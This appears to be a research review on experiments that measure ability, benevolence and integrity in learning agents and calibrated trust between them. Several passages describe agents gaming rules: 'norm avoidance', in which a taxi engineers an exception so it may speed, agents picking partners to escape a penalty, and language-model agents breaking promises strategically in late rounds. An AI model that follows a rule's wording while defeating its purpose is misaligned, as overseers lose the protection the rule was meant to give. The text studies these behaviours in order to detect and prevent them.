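An agent has nothing to gain by incurring a penalty if that penalty is its only reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way, basing each agent's reward on a simplified moral theory. The agents played in pairs, choosing in every round whether to cooperate or defect. In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators receive 3 each and two defectors receive 2 each. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator receives 1.

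| Agent | What it learns from in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-mixed | Equality and kindness, equally weighted after rescaling |

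Every pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. By the end, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with everyone in the prisoner's dilemma. In every run, they cooperated with one another and the selfish agent exploited them. The equality agent defected against the selfish agent, and two equality agents defected against each other in half the runs. The equality agent had not finished learning, and with more rounds it slowly moved toward full cooperation.

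Tennant and colleagues also used two games that give players less reason to defect. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, the selfish agent reached mutual cooperation with the four cooperative types in over 40% of runs. In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both, it did so in over 55%.

The deontological agent follows a rule and the utilitarian agent weighs consequences, yet they behaved alike in all three games. These games therefore can't distinguish integrity from benevolence. Cooperating always increases the total payoff in these games, so a utilitarian agent, which in effect has *w* = 1, never has a reason to break the norm. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 8 instead of 4, the total would be 9, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Only the utilitarian agent would then have a reason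 to defect.

The deontological agent would resist any temptation of this sort, even with a penalty of only 5, because its reward doesn't include the game's payoffs. But when its opponent has just defected, both actions earn 0, so its reward gives it no reason to cooperate. Its steady cooperation with the selfish agent therefore can't come from the norm, and may reflect how the program breaks ties between equal estimates. The result is weak evidence that principled agents are necessarily easy to exploit.

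### A limit on expected violations

The second method lets a trustee learn from both its task reward and its rules while keeping the two separate. Alcaraz builds on work by Neufeld, in which an agent learns to estimate, for each action, the reward and the number of violations it can expect from then on. The agent first discards the actions that exceed a limit on expected violations, then takes the action with the highest expected reward among the rest. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the one with the fewest expected violations.

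Alcaraz's main version is stricter and keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations. One example is a taxi near a waiting customer and a parking spot, in a city with a 50 kph speed limit.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 kph | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 kph | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 kph | 80 | 1 |

The taxi discards both stopping and driving at 70, then chooses to drive at 50. It would do the same if stopping were worth 1,000. If each violation instead carried a penalty of 30, stopping would be worth 70 and the taxi would stop.

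The estimate of violations should not discount the future in the way the estimate of reward does. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation ten steps away would count as only 0.35 of a violation. For tasks that end, Alcaraz recommends a factor of 1, so that a distant but unavoidable violation counts in full.

In a simulated town on a 10 × 10 grid, the strict agent quickly learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. In a version where one pavement tile offered a shortcut, the strict agent stayed off the pavement, while an agent with a tolerance of one violation took the shortcut and earned more. Alcaraz compared only these two kinds of agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent trained with a penalty would have done.

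A limit above zero lets a trustee save its breaches for the largest temptations. Suppose it may break at most 5 of every 100 promises, and the item is worth 3 in 95 encounters and 50 in the other five. With *w* = 0 and *p* = 0.9, each breach gains it 1.2 in the ordinary encounters and 48.2 in the rare ones, so it does best by using its whole allowance on the rare ones. It will then have kept 95% of its promises but failed the trustor every time the temptation was large.

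Even a strict limit depends on correct estimates. If the item was never worth more than 5 in training, the network was not trained on a value of 50 and may wrongly predict that taking the item involves no violation.

### Blocking forbidden actions

The third method restricts which actions the policy can choose. Alcaraz describes a design by Neufeld and co-authors in which a supervisor receives the agent's observations, works out which of the possible actions are legal, and lets the agent choose only among those. In the worked example, the supervisor would remove the option of taking the item once the trustee had promised to help, so the trustee would keep its promise whatever the item was worth.

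This works only for the violations that the supervisor's author foresaw. Suppose the author forbade only taking the item, but the trustee can also push it into a corridor and collect it in a later encounter. If pushing the item increases its reward, a trustee that trains with the block in place will learn to push it. The more valuable the item, the more the trustee gains from any violation the list omits.

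A supervisor that checks one action at a time may also let the agent reach a state where every action breaks a rule. Burgess mentions an agent that promises 10 parking spaces to 20 cars. No promise breaks a rule when the agent makes it, but the agent can't keep them all if all the cars arrive together. The supervisor then has no legal action to offer, and the agent has never learned which violation would be least serious. An agent that estimates its future violations can learn that the eleventh promise is likely to lead to one, and decline to make it.

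A block is also a form of control, so good conduct under a block is weak evidence of integrity. A gatekeeper trained with a block in place may have no tendency to keep promises, and in that case it will break them if someone removes the block. A penalty changes the policy itself, so the gatekeeper can keep its promises after training, when the penalty no longer applies. A block is the better protection when a single foreseeable breach would be disastrous. For an experiment on integrity as a property of the agent, a penalty or a limit is closer to what Mayer and his co-authors meant.

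### Following a rule while defeating its purpose

An agent can also follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. In one version of Alcaraz's town, the taxi was allowed to exceed the speed limit in the evening with a passenger on board, because it then counted as late. It received no penalty for waiting before it picked anyone up, so the trained taxi waited for evening, collected its passenger and drove fast.

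Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A gatekeeper that has promised to open the gate "unless I am recharging" could do the same by plugging itself in as the porter approaches. A penalty, a limit or a block would not prevent this, because the gatekeeper has broken no rule.

Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent also estimate how often it will depart from a rule under an exception that it brought about itself. The agent minimises violations first, then these departures, and only then considers its reward. Alcaraz tested the method on six small cases. In one, a tram may speed only when it is behind schedule, but it can make itself late by waiting for more passengers. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one case. An agent with the extra estimate did so in four, and two refinements of the method raised this to five and six. Alcaraz designed the cases around the definition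 of norm avoidance, so they are good evidence that the method implements the definition, but weaker evidence that it will catch avoidance in a larger task.

Agents can also avoid a norm by choosing their partners. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), each agent in a population of 16 chose a partner for the prisoner's dilemma in each of 30,000 episodes. Agents could see each potential partner's last move. The researchers added antisocial types, including one rewarded for defecting and one that tried to minimise the total payoff.

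In the population with eight deontological agents and one agent of each other type, the deontological agents mostly chose those two antisocial types as partners. Their norm penalised them only for defecting against an agent that had just cooperated, so they were least likely to violate it with a partner that had just defected. They kept cooperating almost all the time, and their partners exploited them. Across the study's populations, deontological agents generally earned the lowest game payoffs of any type. About 60% of choices in the mostly deontological population were cooperative, compared with about 70% where utilitarian or kindness agents were in the majority.

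The easiest way for a trustee with *c* = 2 to avoid the penalty is to make no promises. It can then take the item whenever a trustor relies on it anyway. An experimenter should therefore record how often a trustee promises when asked, as well as how many promises it keeps.

### Scoring broken promises

So far a trustee has either kept a promise or broken it, but many promises are about quantities. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) had three agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (now an old model), trade resources for ten rounds. Each agent received 15 units of its own resource per round, and sets of different resources were worth more than the same number of identical units. In each round the agents negotiated by offering specific quantities, then independently decided how much to hand over. Nothing enforced their promises, and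 afterwards each agent saw what the others had delivered.

Every breach in this design has a value, so Wang and colleagues could group breaches by size and measure how much the wronged agent then reduced its trade with the offender.

| Value of the breach | Reduction in later exchange |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 33.3% |
| 5 to 10 | 65.1% |
| 10 to 15 | 97% |

The design may explain part of this pattern, because the researchers set each agent's affinity score for a partner to fall after a breach. Still, the figures give experimenters a reason to record the size of a breach and not only whether one occurred.

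A simple score for a trained trustee is its shortfall as a share of what it promised. If it promises 10 units and delivers 7, the shortfall is 30%. The experimenter should calculate this separately for each promise and count any surplus as zero shortfall. A trustee that promises 10 units twice, then delivers 14 and 6, has delivered the promised total but fallen 40% short on one promise.

The score should also leave out honest failures, such as the 10% of encounters in which a trustee with *p* = 0.9 tries to help but fails. A conditional promise counts only if its condition holds or the trustee prevented it from holding. Even a deliberate breach may need closer examination, because keeping a promise can harm the trustor.

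Wang and colleagues' results also show that motives other than integrity can affect a promise-keeping score. Agents broke more promises in the last rounds, when future trade mattered less, so some of the earlier promise-keeping was probably strategic. In another experiment, prompts made agents either selfish or concerned with mutual benefit. The selfish agents broke more promises, mostly by delivering less than they had agreed, while the others usually delivered the exact amount. The prompts changed something closer to benevolence than to integrity, but they also changed how often agents kept their promises. Including rounds without promises would help an experimenter separate benevolence from integrity.

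## Testing that the three settings are separate

An experimenter can set *p*, *w* and *c* independently, but all three can affect the same choice. For instance, Wang and colleagues' prompts changed both how selfish their agents were and how often they kept their promises. An experimenter who claims to have raised a trustee's integrity therefore has to show that promise-keeping changed because of *c*, not because of ability or benevolence.

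### How one setting can change another's measure

In the worked example, some of the overlap comes from the task. Helping is worth p(2 + 6w) to the trustee, so lowering ability alone can make a benevolent trustee stop helping.

Training can add overlap that the formula doesn't predict, because a policy network uses many of the same parameters for everything it does. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found a side effect of this kind in five now-old language models. They rewrote about 3,700 chatbot replies in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and trained the models on them. This raised the models' error rate on factual and medical questions by 7.43 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

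The models probably kept the relevant knowledge, since their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, except for one small model on one test. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth seems to have caused the errors, rather than the extra training.

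The cold-style control is worth copying, even though a warm manner is not benevolence in Mayer's sense. Suppose trustees trained with a penalty for breaking promises are also less skilful. The experimenter could train another group with an equal penalty for taking the item after an irrelevant signal, such as a flashing lamp. If skill falls as much in that group, the cause is training with a penalty, whether or not it involves promises.

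Side effects can also be hard to predict. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), pushing language models toward anger made their language more toxic, as one might expect, but prompting them to be more open to experience improved their awareness of privacy. It is therefore safer to measure all three qualities in every trustee, including the two the experimenter didn't mean to change.

### Eight trustees

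A crossed design includes every combination of high and low ability, benevolence and integrity. There are eight combinations, and training each from five random starting points (seeds) gives 40 policies. Each combination needs several seeds because a single network can't show what a setting usually does.

Each quality has a direct measure:

- **Ability:** how often help succeeds when the trustee attempts it.
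- **Benevolence:** how often the trustee helps when it has made no promise.
- **Integrity:** how often the trustee keeps a promise when it is tempted to break it.

The table shows what the best policy would do for each combination in the worked example, with the private item worth 3.

| *p* | *w* | *c* | Type | Value of helping | Without a promise | After a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
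| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Selfish | 1.8 | Takes the item | Takes the item |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 | Promise-bound | 1.8 | Takes the item | Helps |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | Benevolent | 3.96 | Helps | Helps |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | Benevolent and promise-bound | 3.96 | Helps | Helps |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Selfish | 1.2 | Takes the item | Takes the item |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | Promise-bound | 1.2 | Takes the item | Takes the item |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Benevolent | 2.64 | Takes the item | Takes the item |
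| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | Benevolent and promise-bound | 2.64 | Takes the item | Helps |

At *p* = 0.9, the benevolent and promise-bound types both help after a promise, but only the benevolent type helps without one. A trustor that always asked for a promise could therefore never tell the two types apart.

At *p* = 0.6, the benevolent type and the promise-bound type both stop helping and look selfish. Only the trustee with both qualities helps, and only after a promise. This is a reason to train all eight combinations instead of changing one setting at a time. An experimenter who started with the selfish trustee at *p* = 0.6 and raised *w* alone, then *c* alone, would see no change either time and might conclude that neither setting worked.

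Cutting the private item's value to 2 makes both the benevolent type and the promise-bound type behave differently from the selfish type, which still takes the item. The benevolent type with *p* = 0.6 now helps, because helping is worth 2.64 to it and the item is worth only 2. The promise-bound type now keeps its promise, because taking the item after promising is worth only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to it.

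### Checking which setting moves which measure

The effect of a setting on a measure is the measure's average over the four combinations where the setting is high, minus its average over the four where it is low. For example, when the item is worth 3, two of the four trustees with high *w* help without a promise and none of the four with low *w* do, so the effect of *w* is 50 percentage points. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

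| Measure | Effect of raising *p* | Effect of raising *w* | Effect of raising *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when helping, no item available | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Help without a promise, item worth 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Help without a promise, item worth 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Promises kept, item worth 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Promises kept, item worth 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Promises kept, item worth 1 more than helping | 0 | 0 | 100 |

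The design fails the test when the item is worth 3. Ability then affects unpromised help as much as benevolence does, and all three settings affect promise-keeping equally. The problem is the item's value, since each trustee has exactly the *p*, *w* and *c* that the experimenter intended. Any value between 1.8 and 2.64 would make unpromised help depend on *w* alone.

A smaller item doesn't fix the measure of integrity, because benevolent trustees, who would help even without a promise, keep their promises whether or not *c* is high. The item has to be worth more to each trustee than helping is. To set its value, the experimenter can raise it until the trustee stops helping when no promise has been made, then add 1. For example, the benevolent type with *p* = 0.9 would face an item worth 4.96, and the selfish type with *p* = 0.6 would face one worth 2.2. Every trustee with *c* = 1.5 then keeps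 its promise, and every trustee with *c* = 0 breaks it.

Measuring ability also requires care, because trustees can choose when to help. Suppose help succeeds with probability 0.9 in half of encounters and 0.5 in the other half, and the trustee can tell them apart. With the item worth 3, a trustee with *w* = 0.4 helps only in the easy encounters and succeeds 90% of the time. If *w* rises to 1, helping in the hard encounters is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the trustee helps in all of them. Its success rate then falls to 70%, which makes it look less able although only its benevolence has changed. If the experimenter removes the item, the trustee helps every time and succeeds 70% of the time at either value of *w*.

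Effects in trained policies will be messier than these. The experimenter should calculate each effect with its uncertainty across seeds, and conclude that a setting is separate only if it clearly moves its own measure more than the other settings do. The comparison also depends on how much each setting was changed. If *w* rose only from 0 to 0.05 while *p* rose from 0.6 to 0.9, ability might seem to dominate every measure just because benevolence changed so little. The experimenter should first choose levels of each setting that make a large difference to its own measure.

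### When keeping a promise is worse for the trustor

In most encounters benevolence and integrity both favour helping, so a trustee with both qualities can be hard to distinguish from one with only benevolence. A conflict test makes them favour different actions. After promising to help, the trustee discovers that it can instead do something that is certain to give the trustor 12 points and itself 0. Doing so breaks the promise, and the penalty *c* now applies to any breach. With *p* = 0.9, the options have these values for the trustee:

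| Trustee | Help as promised | Give the trustor 12 | Take the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.4, *c* = 0 | 3.96 | 4.8 | 3 |
| *w* = 0.4, *c* = 1.5 | 3.96 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The trustee with *c* = 0 breaks its promise to benefit the trustor, and the one with *c* = 1.5 keeps it. At *p* = 0.6, both break the promise, because helping is worth only 2.64. Reducing the trustor's gain from 12 to 8 makes the two trustees behave differently again.

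If the trustee is right about the 12 points, a trustor that cares only about points in this encounter should prefer the promise-breaker, because promised help brings it an average of only 5.4. If the trustor gets nothing when the trustee is wrong, breaking the promise is better on average only if the trustee is right more than 45% of the time. The trustor may also have made plans that depend on the promised help, and the trustee may not know about them.

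The two trustees also respond differently to other temptations. If the private item were worth 4, the trustee with *c* = 0 would take it even after promising to help, because 3.96 is less than 4. The trustee with *c* = 1.5 would still help. It would break its promise, however, if doing so gained the trustor more than 13.65 points.

The conflict largely disappears if the trustee can ask to be released from its promise. The trustor would agree in order to gain 12 points, the penalty would no longer apply, and both trustees would then choose the better option for the trustor. The trustee with *c* = 1.5 is therefore more trustworthy when it can ask. When it can't, which trustee is more trustworthy depends on the trustor, because Mayer's definition of integrity requires a principle that the trustor accepts. Some trustors want promises kept even at their own expense, for example because they need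 to plan. Others accept only the weaker principle that a trustee should keep its promises unless breaking them is better for the trustor, which the promise-breaker has not violated.

### Separable or independent

The crossed design relies on Mayer and colleagues' claim that the three qualities are related but separable. *A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing* (Allen, Kizilcec and Redish, 2026) disputes how distinct they are. It cites McEvily and Tortoriello, who found that surveys do not reliably distinguish the three, and Legood and co-authors, who argue that this is because the three are not truly independent.

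Allen and colleagues explain the overlap by how people decide whether to rely on someone. In their account, people use a deliberative system to imagine the consequences, an instinctual system to respond to signs of group membership, and a procedural system to repeat routines that have worked before. All three systems use information about ability, benevolence and integrity, so people's perceptions of these qualities are unlikely to vary independently.

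This objection is stronger against the surveys than against the 1995 claim. Two qualities can be separable and still correlate, as height and weight do. Mayer and his co-authors need only show that some trustees have one quality without another, such as the manager who knows the company's politics but has no attachment to the employee. The correlated perceptions in Colquitt and colleagues' meta-analysis don't rule out such trustees, but they make it hard to infer from a trustor's low opinion which quality the trustee lacks.

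In a crossed design, *p*, *w* and *c* are uncorrelated because the experimenter chose the combinations. If the measures of behaviour still correlate, the cause must be the task, the training or chance. If a trustor's ratings correlate with each other more strongly than the measures of the behaviour it saw, the extra correlation comes from the trustor or from the questions. The experimenter can therefore study the overlap that Allen and colleagues describe without assuming that it also exists in the trustees.

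Their account also suggests a limit on what an artificial trustor can reveal. They identify the procedural system with model-free learning, in which an agent learns which actions bring reward without predicting their consequences. Many reinforcement learning agents learn this way. A porter that learns this way might rely on a gatekeeper after many good outcomes without distinguishing the gatekeeper's skill from its concern, so the porter's reliance would be poor evidence of either.

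### How language models represent and weigh the three qualities

Language models can rate each quality separately, so we can test whether a trustor distinguishes them. Lerman and Dover (2025) did this in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, using a crossed design with written descriptions. Five older models from OpenAI and Google read about people with high or low competence, benevolence and integrity. The descriptions also varied in age, gender and religion, which made 144 versions for each of five scenarios. Each model made a decision about the person, such as how much to lend them, then answered a questionnaire about the three qualities. There were 43,200 runs in all.

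The models distinguished some qualities better than others. Across models and scenarios, correlations between ratings ranged from −.20 to .44 for competence and benevolence and from .13 to .73 for benevolence and integrity. Most were lower than those in people's ratings. Since the descriptions varied the qualities independently, the remaining correlation came from the models or from the wording of the descriptions and questions.

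The effect of each quality also depended on the decision. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for competence, on a scale of 1 to 5, raised GPT-5's loan by about $16,500, and each point for integrity raised it by about $9,900. Each point for benevolence lowered the loan by about $1,900, but benevolence had a small positive effect on how many hours GPT-5 would leave a child with a babysitter. So a single set of weights would misdescribe even this one model. Lerman and Dover acknowledge that the ratings and decisions came from the same conversations, which could have inflated the links between them.

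In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) looked for the qualities inside GPT-J-6B, a small and old open model. They had another model write 100 one-line stories in which a colleague shows a quality and 100 in which she shows the opposite. They ran the stories through GPT-J and subtracted its average internal activity on one set from its average on the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that represents the quality.

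They then compared each direction with the one for trust, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Ability scored 0.86, integrity 0.56 and benevolence −0.14. "Willingness" scored 0.89, although its stories showed a colleague willing to help and the benevolence stories also showed a colleague helping. Such different scores for similar behaviour suggest that the method is sensitive to the wording of the stories, so the low benevolence score does not establish that benevolence has little to do with trust in this model. Debnath and colleagues also do not report how close the three qualities are to one another, so their scores cannot show whether the model separates them.

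*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) used 1,400 consumers' stories about their experiences, which readers had rated for trustworthiness. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the internal activity of three small models whether a story had a high or low rating. The best probe for each model was right 62% to 67% of the time. Probes for fairness, certainty and the writer's own responsibility were among the most successful. Fairness is close to integrity, but the study didn't test Mayer's three qualities. A successful probe for fairness shows that the model contains information about fairness, but not that the model uses it to judge trustworthiness.

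These studies concern trustors, so they provide no direct evidence about a trustee's policy. A model could represent benevolence and integrity as entirely separate even if every gatekeeper it met had both or neither. A trustor's opinion can also change while the trustee's policy stays the same. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, found that a few turns of friendly conversation made GPT-4o report much more faith in its partner, although the partner had done nothing to earn it. Across their experiments, the trust that models reported was either barely or strongly negatively related to the trust they showed in their behaviour.

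A trustor's behaviour can mislead too, even when it responds to the right evidence. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven recent models pairs of records with different evidence about a partner. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decision in every pair where it should have and in no others, but it made the best decision for both records in only 86% of pairs. In one case it chose more protection than it needed after the partner had succeeded, and even more after the partner had failed. Its choices were therefore poor evidence of how reliable the partner was, even though they were good evidence that the partner's record had changed.

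An experimenter can use the eight trustees to check a trustor's judgements against known settings. At *p* = 0.6 with the item worth 3, the selfish, promise-bound and benevolent trustees behave identically, so a trustor that judges only by their behaviour should rate them the same. If it rates them differently, it must be responding to something else, such as the tone of their messages. When the item is worth 2, the three behave differently, so a trustor that still rates them the same has missed the difference.

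## Measuring reliance and calibration between artificial partners

A trustor may be able to tell the eight trustees apart and still rely on them too much or too little. To detect this, an experimenter has to record how much the trustor relies on each trustee and compare that with how much reliance the trustee's behaviour warrants. Studies of artificial agents often report trust as a single number, which may describe the trustee's trustworthiness, the trustor's reliance or the team's score, although any of these can rise while another falls.

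### Trustworthiness, reliance and team score

In the worked example, successful help earns the trustor 6 points and the trustee 2, for a total of 8. If the trustee takes the item, the trustee gets 3 points and the trustor gets none. If the trustor works alone, it gets 2 points, and we can assume the trustee gets none. The table gives averages per encounter for four pairs.

| Pair | Successful help when relied on | How often the trustor relies | Team score | Trustor's own score |
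|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable trustee, wary trustor | 90% | 10% | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| Thieving trustee, credulous trustor | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0 |
| Willing but weak trustee, credulous trustor | 20% | 100% | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Willing but weak trustee, more cautious trustor | 20% | 50% | 1.80 | 1.60 |

The thief and its credulous partner score higher as a team than the dependable trustee and its wary partner, although the thief never helps and its partner ends up with nothing. The team score doesn't show this because it counts points regardless of who receives them. With the weak trustee, the team score rises when the trustor relies less on the trustee.

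Relying on a trustee is worthwhile only if help succeeds more than a third of the time. A well-calibrated trustor would therefore always rely on the dependable trustee and never on the thief or the weak trustee. All four trustors are therefore miscalibrated, which an experimenter can detect only by recording trustworthiness and reliance separately.

### What money returned in a trust game reveals

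In the trust game, researchers often measure trust by the amount the trustor sends and trustworthiness by the share the trustee returns. Two reinforcement-learning studies from 2023 help show why researchers cannot infer a motive from either measure.

In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had two players take turns as trustor and trustee, each learning only from its own payoffs. The trustor could send one unit of money, which tripled, and the trustee could return half of the three units or keep them all. For roughly the first hundred rounds, the players learned to keep the money as trustees and to send none as trustors. As trustees, they then learned that keeping the money ended the investments, and began to return half. As trustors, they learned to invest in a partner that had just returned money and to refuse one that had just kept it. Sending and returning became the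 usual pattern with a discount factor of 0.9, but never did with a discount factor of 0.1.

These trustees put no weight on the trustor's reward (*w* = 0 throughout). They returned half the money because they valued future investments, so returning half is not evidence of goodwill when the game continues.

A one-round game can lead to the opposite mistake, where a benevolent trustee looks selfish. Each unit the trustee returns lowers its own reward by 1 and adds *w* to what it values, so it returns nothing unless *w* is above 1. A trustee with *w* = 0.5 would help in the worked example, where help can bring the trustor 6 points, but would keep all the money in the one-round game. An experimenter who compared trustees by the share they returned could rank a selfish trustee in a long game above a benevolent one in a single round.

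Zheng and colleagues also found that the trustee stopped returning money when it could keep less than about a fifth of it, and returned money most often when it could keep at least half. They suggest that the players wanted a fair division, but the players' rewards had no term for fairness. A simpler explanation is that a trustee gains less from the next investment when it has to hand back more.

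*Towards Machines that Trust* concerns the amount sent. If the trustee returns a share *a* of the money with probability *q*, and the money grows by a factor *K* on the way, the trustor does best to send everything when

a × q × K > 1

and nothing when the product is below 1. Simulated trustors learned to do this over 20,000 trials. With *K* = 3, the product is 1.5 both for a trustee that always returns half and for one that returns everything half the time. The trustor should send everything to both, although one is dependable but keeps a lot and the other is generous but erratic.

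The standard trust game does not test ability or integrity. However, the share the trustee returns could reveal benevolence if the experimenter ruled out later repayment, for example with an unannounced last round, and made each returned unit worth several units to the trustor.

### Predicting what a partner will do

In level-based foraging, Di Rienzo and colleagues scored trust as the share of a partner's actions that the trustor predicted correctly. This score measures predictability and cannot detect ability, benevolence or integrity. A trustee that always takes the private item is as predictable as one that always tries to help. The Competence Trust Factor is closer to a measure of ability because it concerns success at a task.

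The score also counts every action equally. Suppose 95 of a gatekeeper's 100 actions are steps along a familiar corridor and the other five are decisions about the gate. A porter that predicts every step but none of the decisions will give the gatekeeper a score of 95%. Gambetta's definition of trust, which the researchers started from, concerns only actions that affect the trustor's own choices, so scoring only the five decisions would fit that definition better.

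Babashov and Gini (2026), in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, define trust as the predicted probability that an opponent will cooperate, which is the action that matters in that game. Their simplest model updates this prediction after every round:

T ← (1 − α)T + αo

Here *o* is 1 if the opponent cooperated and 0 if it defected, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.2, one cooperative move raises *T* from 0.5 to 0.6. Other models use reports from other agents or try to infer the opponent's type.

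The researchers compared five models by how much they earned in 25-round games against 47 fixed strategies. Two models that used other agents' reports earned 63.3 points on average, and the model that used only direct experience earned 61.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two leading models also earned the same against every class of opponent, although one of them ignores direct experience, so the researchers could not distinguish the two from the tournament results.

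An agent's earnings are a poor measure of how accurately it predicts its opponent's moves. In this game, mutual cooperation earns each agent 3 points per round, and defecting against a cooperator earns 5. Over 25 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, an agent that correctly expects cooperation and cooperates earns 75 points, while one that wrongly expects defection and defects earns 125.

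The Brier score, a standard measure of predictions, avoids this problem. It is the average of (T − o)², so lower is better. If a partner cooperates in 90% of rounds, always predicting 0.9 gives a score of 0.09 and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. But even a perfect score would show only that the trustor knows how often its partner cooperates. The trustor would not know whether the partner cooperates out of concern or because it expects favours in return.

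### Better results without accurate trust

In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022), agents learn which neighbours to listen to. In the main experiment, 16 agents on a 4 × 4 grid try to agree on the value 1. Each reliable agent starts with 1 or 0, then repeatedly picks a value at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusts. Unreliable agents always send 0. Reliable agents learn when to switch their trust in each neighbour on or off.

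The researchers report the success rate, trust rate and trust accuracy separately:

- success rate = reliable agents with the correct value / all reliable agents
- trust rate = neighbours trusted / all neighbours, averaged over the reliable agents
- trust accuracy = neighbours judged correctly / all neighbours, averaged in the same way

Learning whom to trust led to a higher success rate than trusting everyone. However, trust accuracy stayed fairly low, and agents often ignored reliable neighbours.

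An agent can have higher trust accuracy and still hold the correct value less often. Suppose it has three reliable neighbours and one unreliable one, and its starting value is correct 90% of the time. If it trusts all four, its trust accuracy is 75%, but it copies the unreliable neighbour's 0 in a fifth of its updates, so it holds the correct value at most 80% of the time. If it trusts none of them, its trust accuracy is only 25%, but it keeps its starting value and is correct 90% of the time.

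The reward may also have made accurate trust hard to learn. An agent receives 1 if it and all its neighbours hold the correct value, and −1 otherwise. If unreliable neighbours count towards this, an agent that has one gets −1 whatever it does, so it has no reason to learn which neighbour is at fault.

Trust accuracy is still useful because it compares the trustor's judgement with the trustee's actual behaviour. Here it measures whether the trustor can identify neighbours that send false values. It cannot distinguish low ability from low integrity, since a neighbour with a broken sensor and one that lies would both send 0.

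In other work, trust is a level inside the agent that need not refer to anyone in particular. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, update this level after each step:

T ← T + αs − βd + κ(T̄ − T)

The trust level *T* stays between −1 and 1. The signal *s* is higher when the outcome is good for the agent, and *d* is higher when it is harmful or unfair. T̄ is a long-term average, and α, β and κ are fixed strengths. For example, if *T* and T̄ are both 0.5 and β is 0.2, an outcome with *s* = 0 and *d* = 1 lowers *T* to 0.3. Agents mostly repeat what has worked when their trust is high and the situation is stable, and explore more otherwise.

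One test used a tower with an agent on each of four floors. A platform carrying four units of food moves down from the top, and each agent can take up to two units. If the upper two agents take two each, the lower two get nothing. The agents change floors at random after every round. Agents with the trust mechanism succeeded in over 90% of episodes, while two standard learning methods never reached stable cooperation. After the researchers forced every agent to be greedy for 200 episodes, the success rate returned to above 90% by about episode 3,000.

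These results are evidence that the mechanism helps the group. But an agent on the bottom floor that receives no food cannot tell who ate its share, so its trust falls in the same way whoever was responsible. With this mechanism, a porter's trust could fall as much after a conveyor jammed as after the gatekeeper refused to help. The trust level summarises how well things have gone for the agent, so it cannot be used to measure a particular partner's ability, benevolence or integrity.

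### When it pays to check

Reliance reveals more about a trustor's beliefs if the trustor can pay for information before deciding. Suppose the trustor in the worked example believes with probability *b* that its partner always helps, with *p* = 0.9, and otherwise never helps. For 0.5 points, it can find out which type of partner it has, and then rely on a helper or work alone. Its options are worth:

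- relying without checking: 5.4b
- checking first: 5.4b + 2(1 − b) − 0.5
- working alone: 2

| Belief *b* | Rely without checking | Check first | Work alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.84 | 2 | Work alone |
| 0.5 | 2.70 | 3.20 | 2 | Check |
| 0.75 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 2 | Rely or check |
| 0.9 | 4.86 | 4.56 | 2 | Rely |

Checking lets the trustor earn 2 points alone when its partner would not have helped. This benefit averages 2(1 − *b*), so checking is not worthwhile when *b* is above 0.75. Relying without checking is therefore evidence of trust. But checking is also not worthwhile when *b* is below about 0.15, because the trustor is then so likely to end up working alone that the information doesn't justify the points spent on it. An experimenter who counts only checks could mistake complete distrust for complete trust, and should also record whether the trustor relies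 on its partner.

We can estimate *b* by varying the reward deducted for a check. A trustor with *b* = 0.8 should accept a deduction of up to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If a trustor switches from checking to relying once the deduction passes 0.4, its *b* is probably about 0.8.

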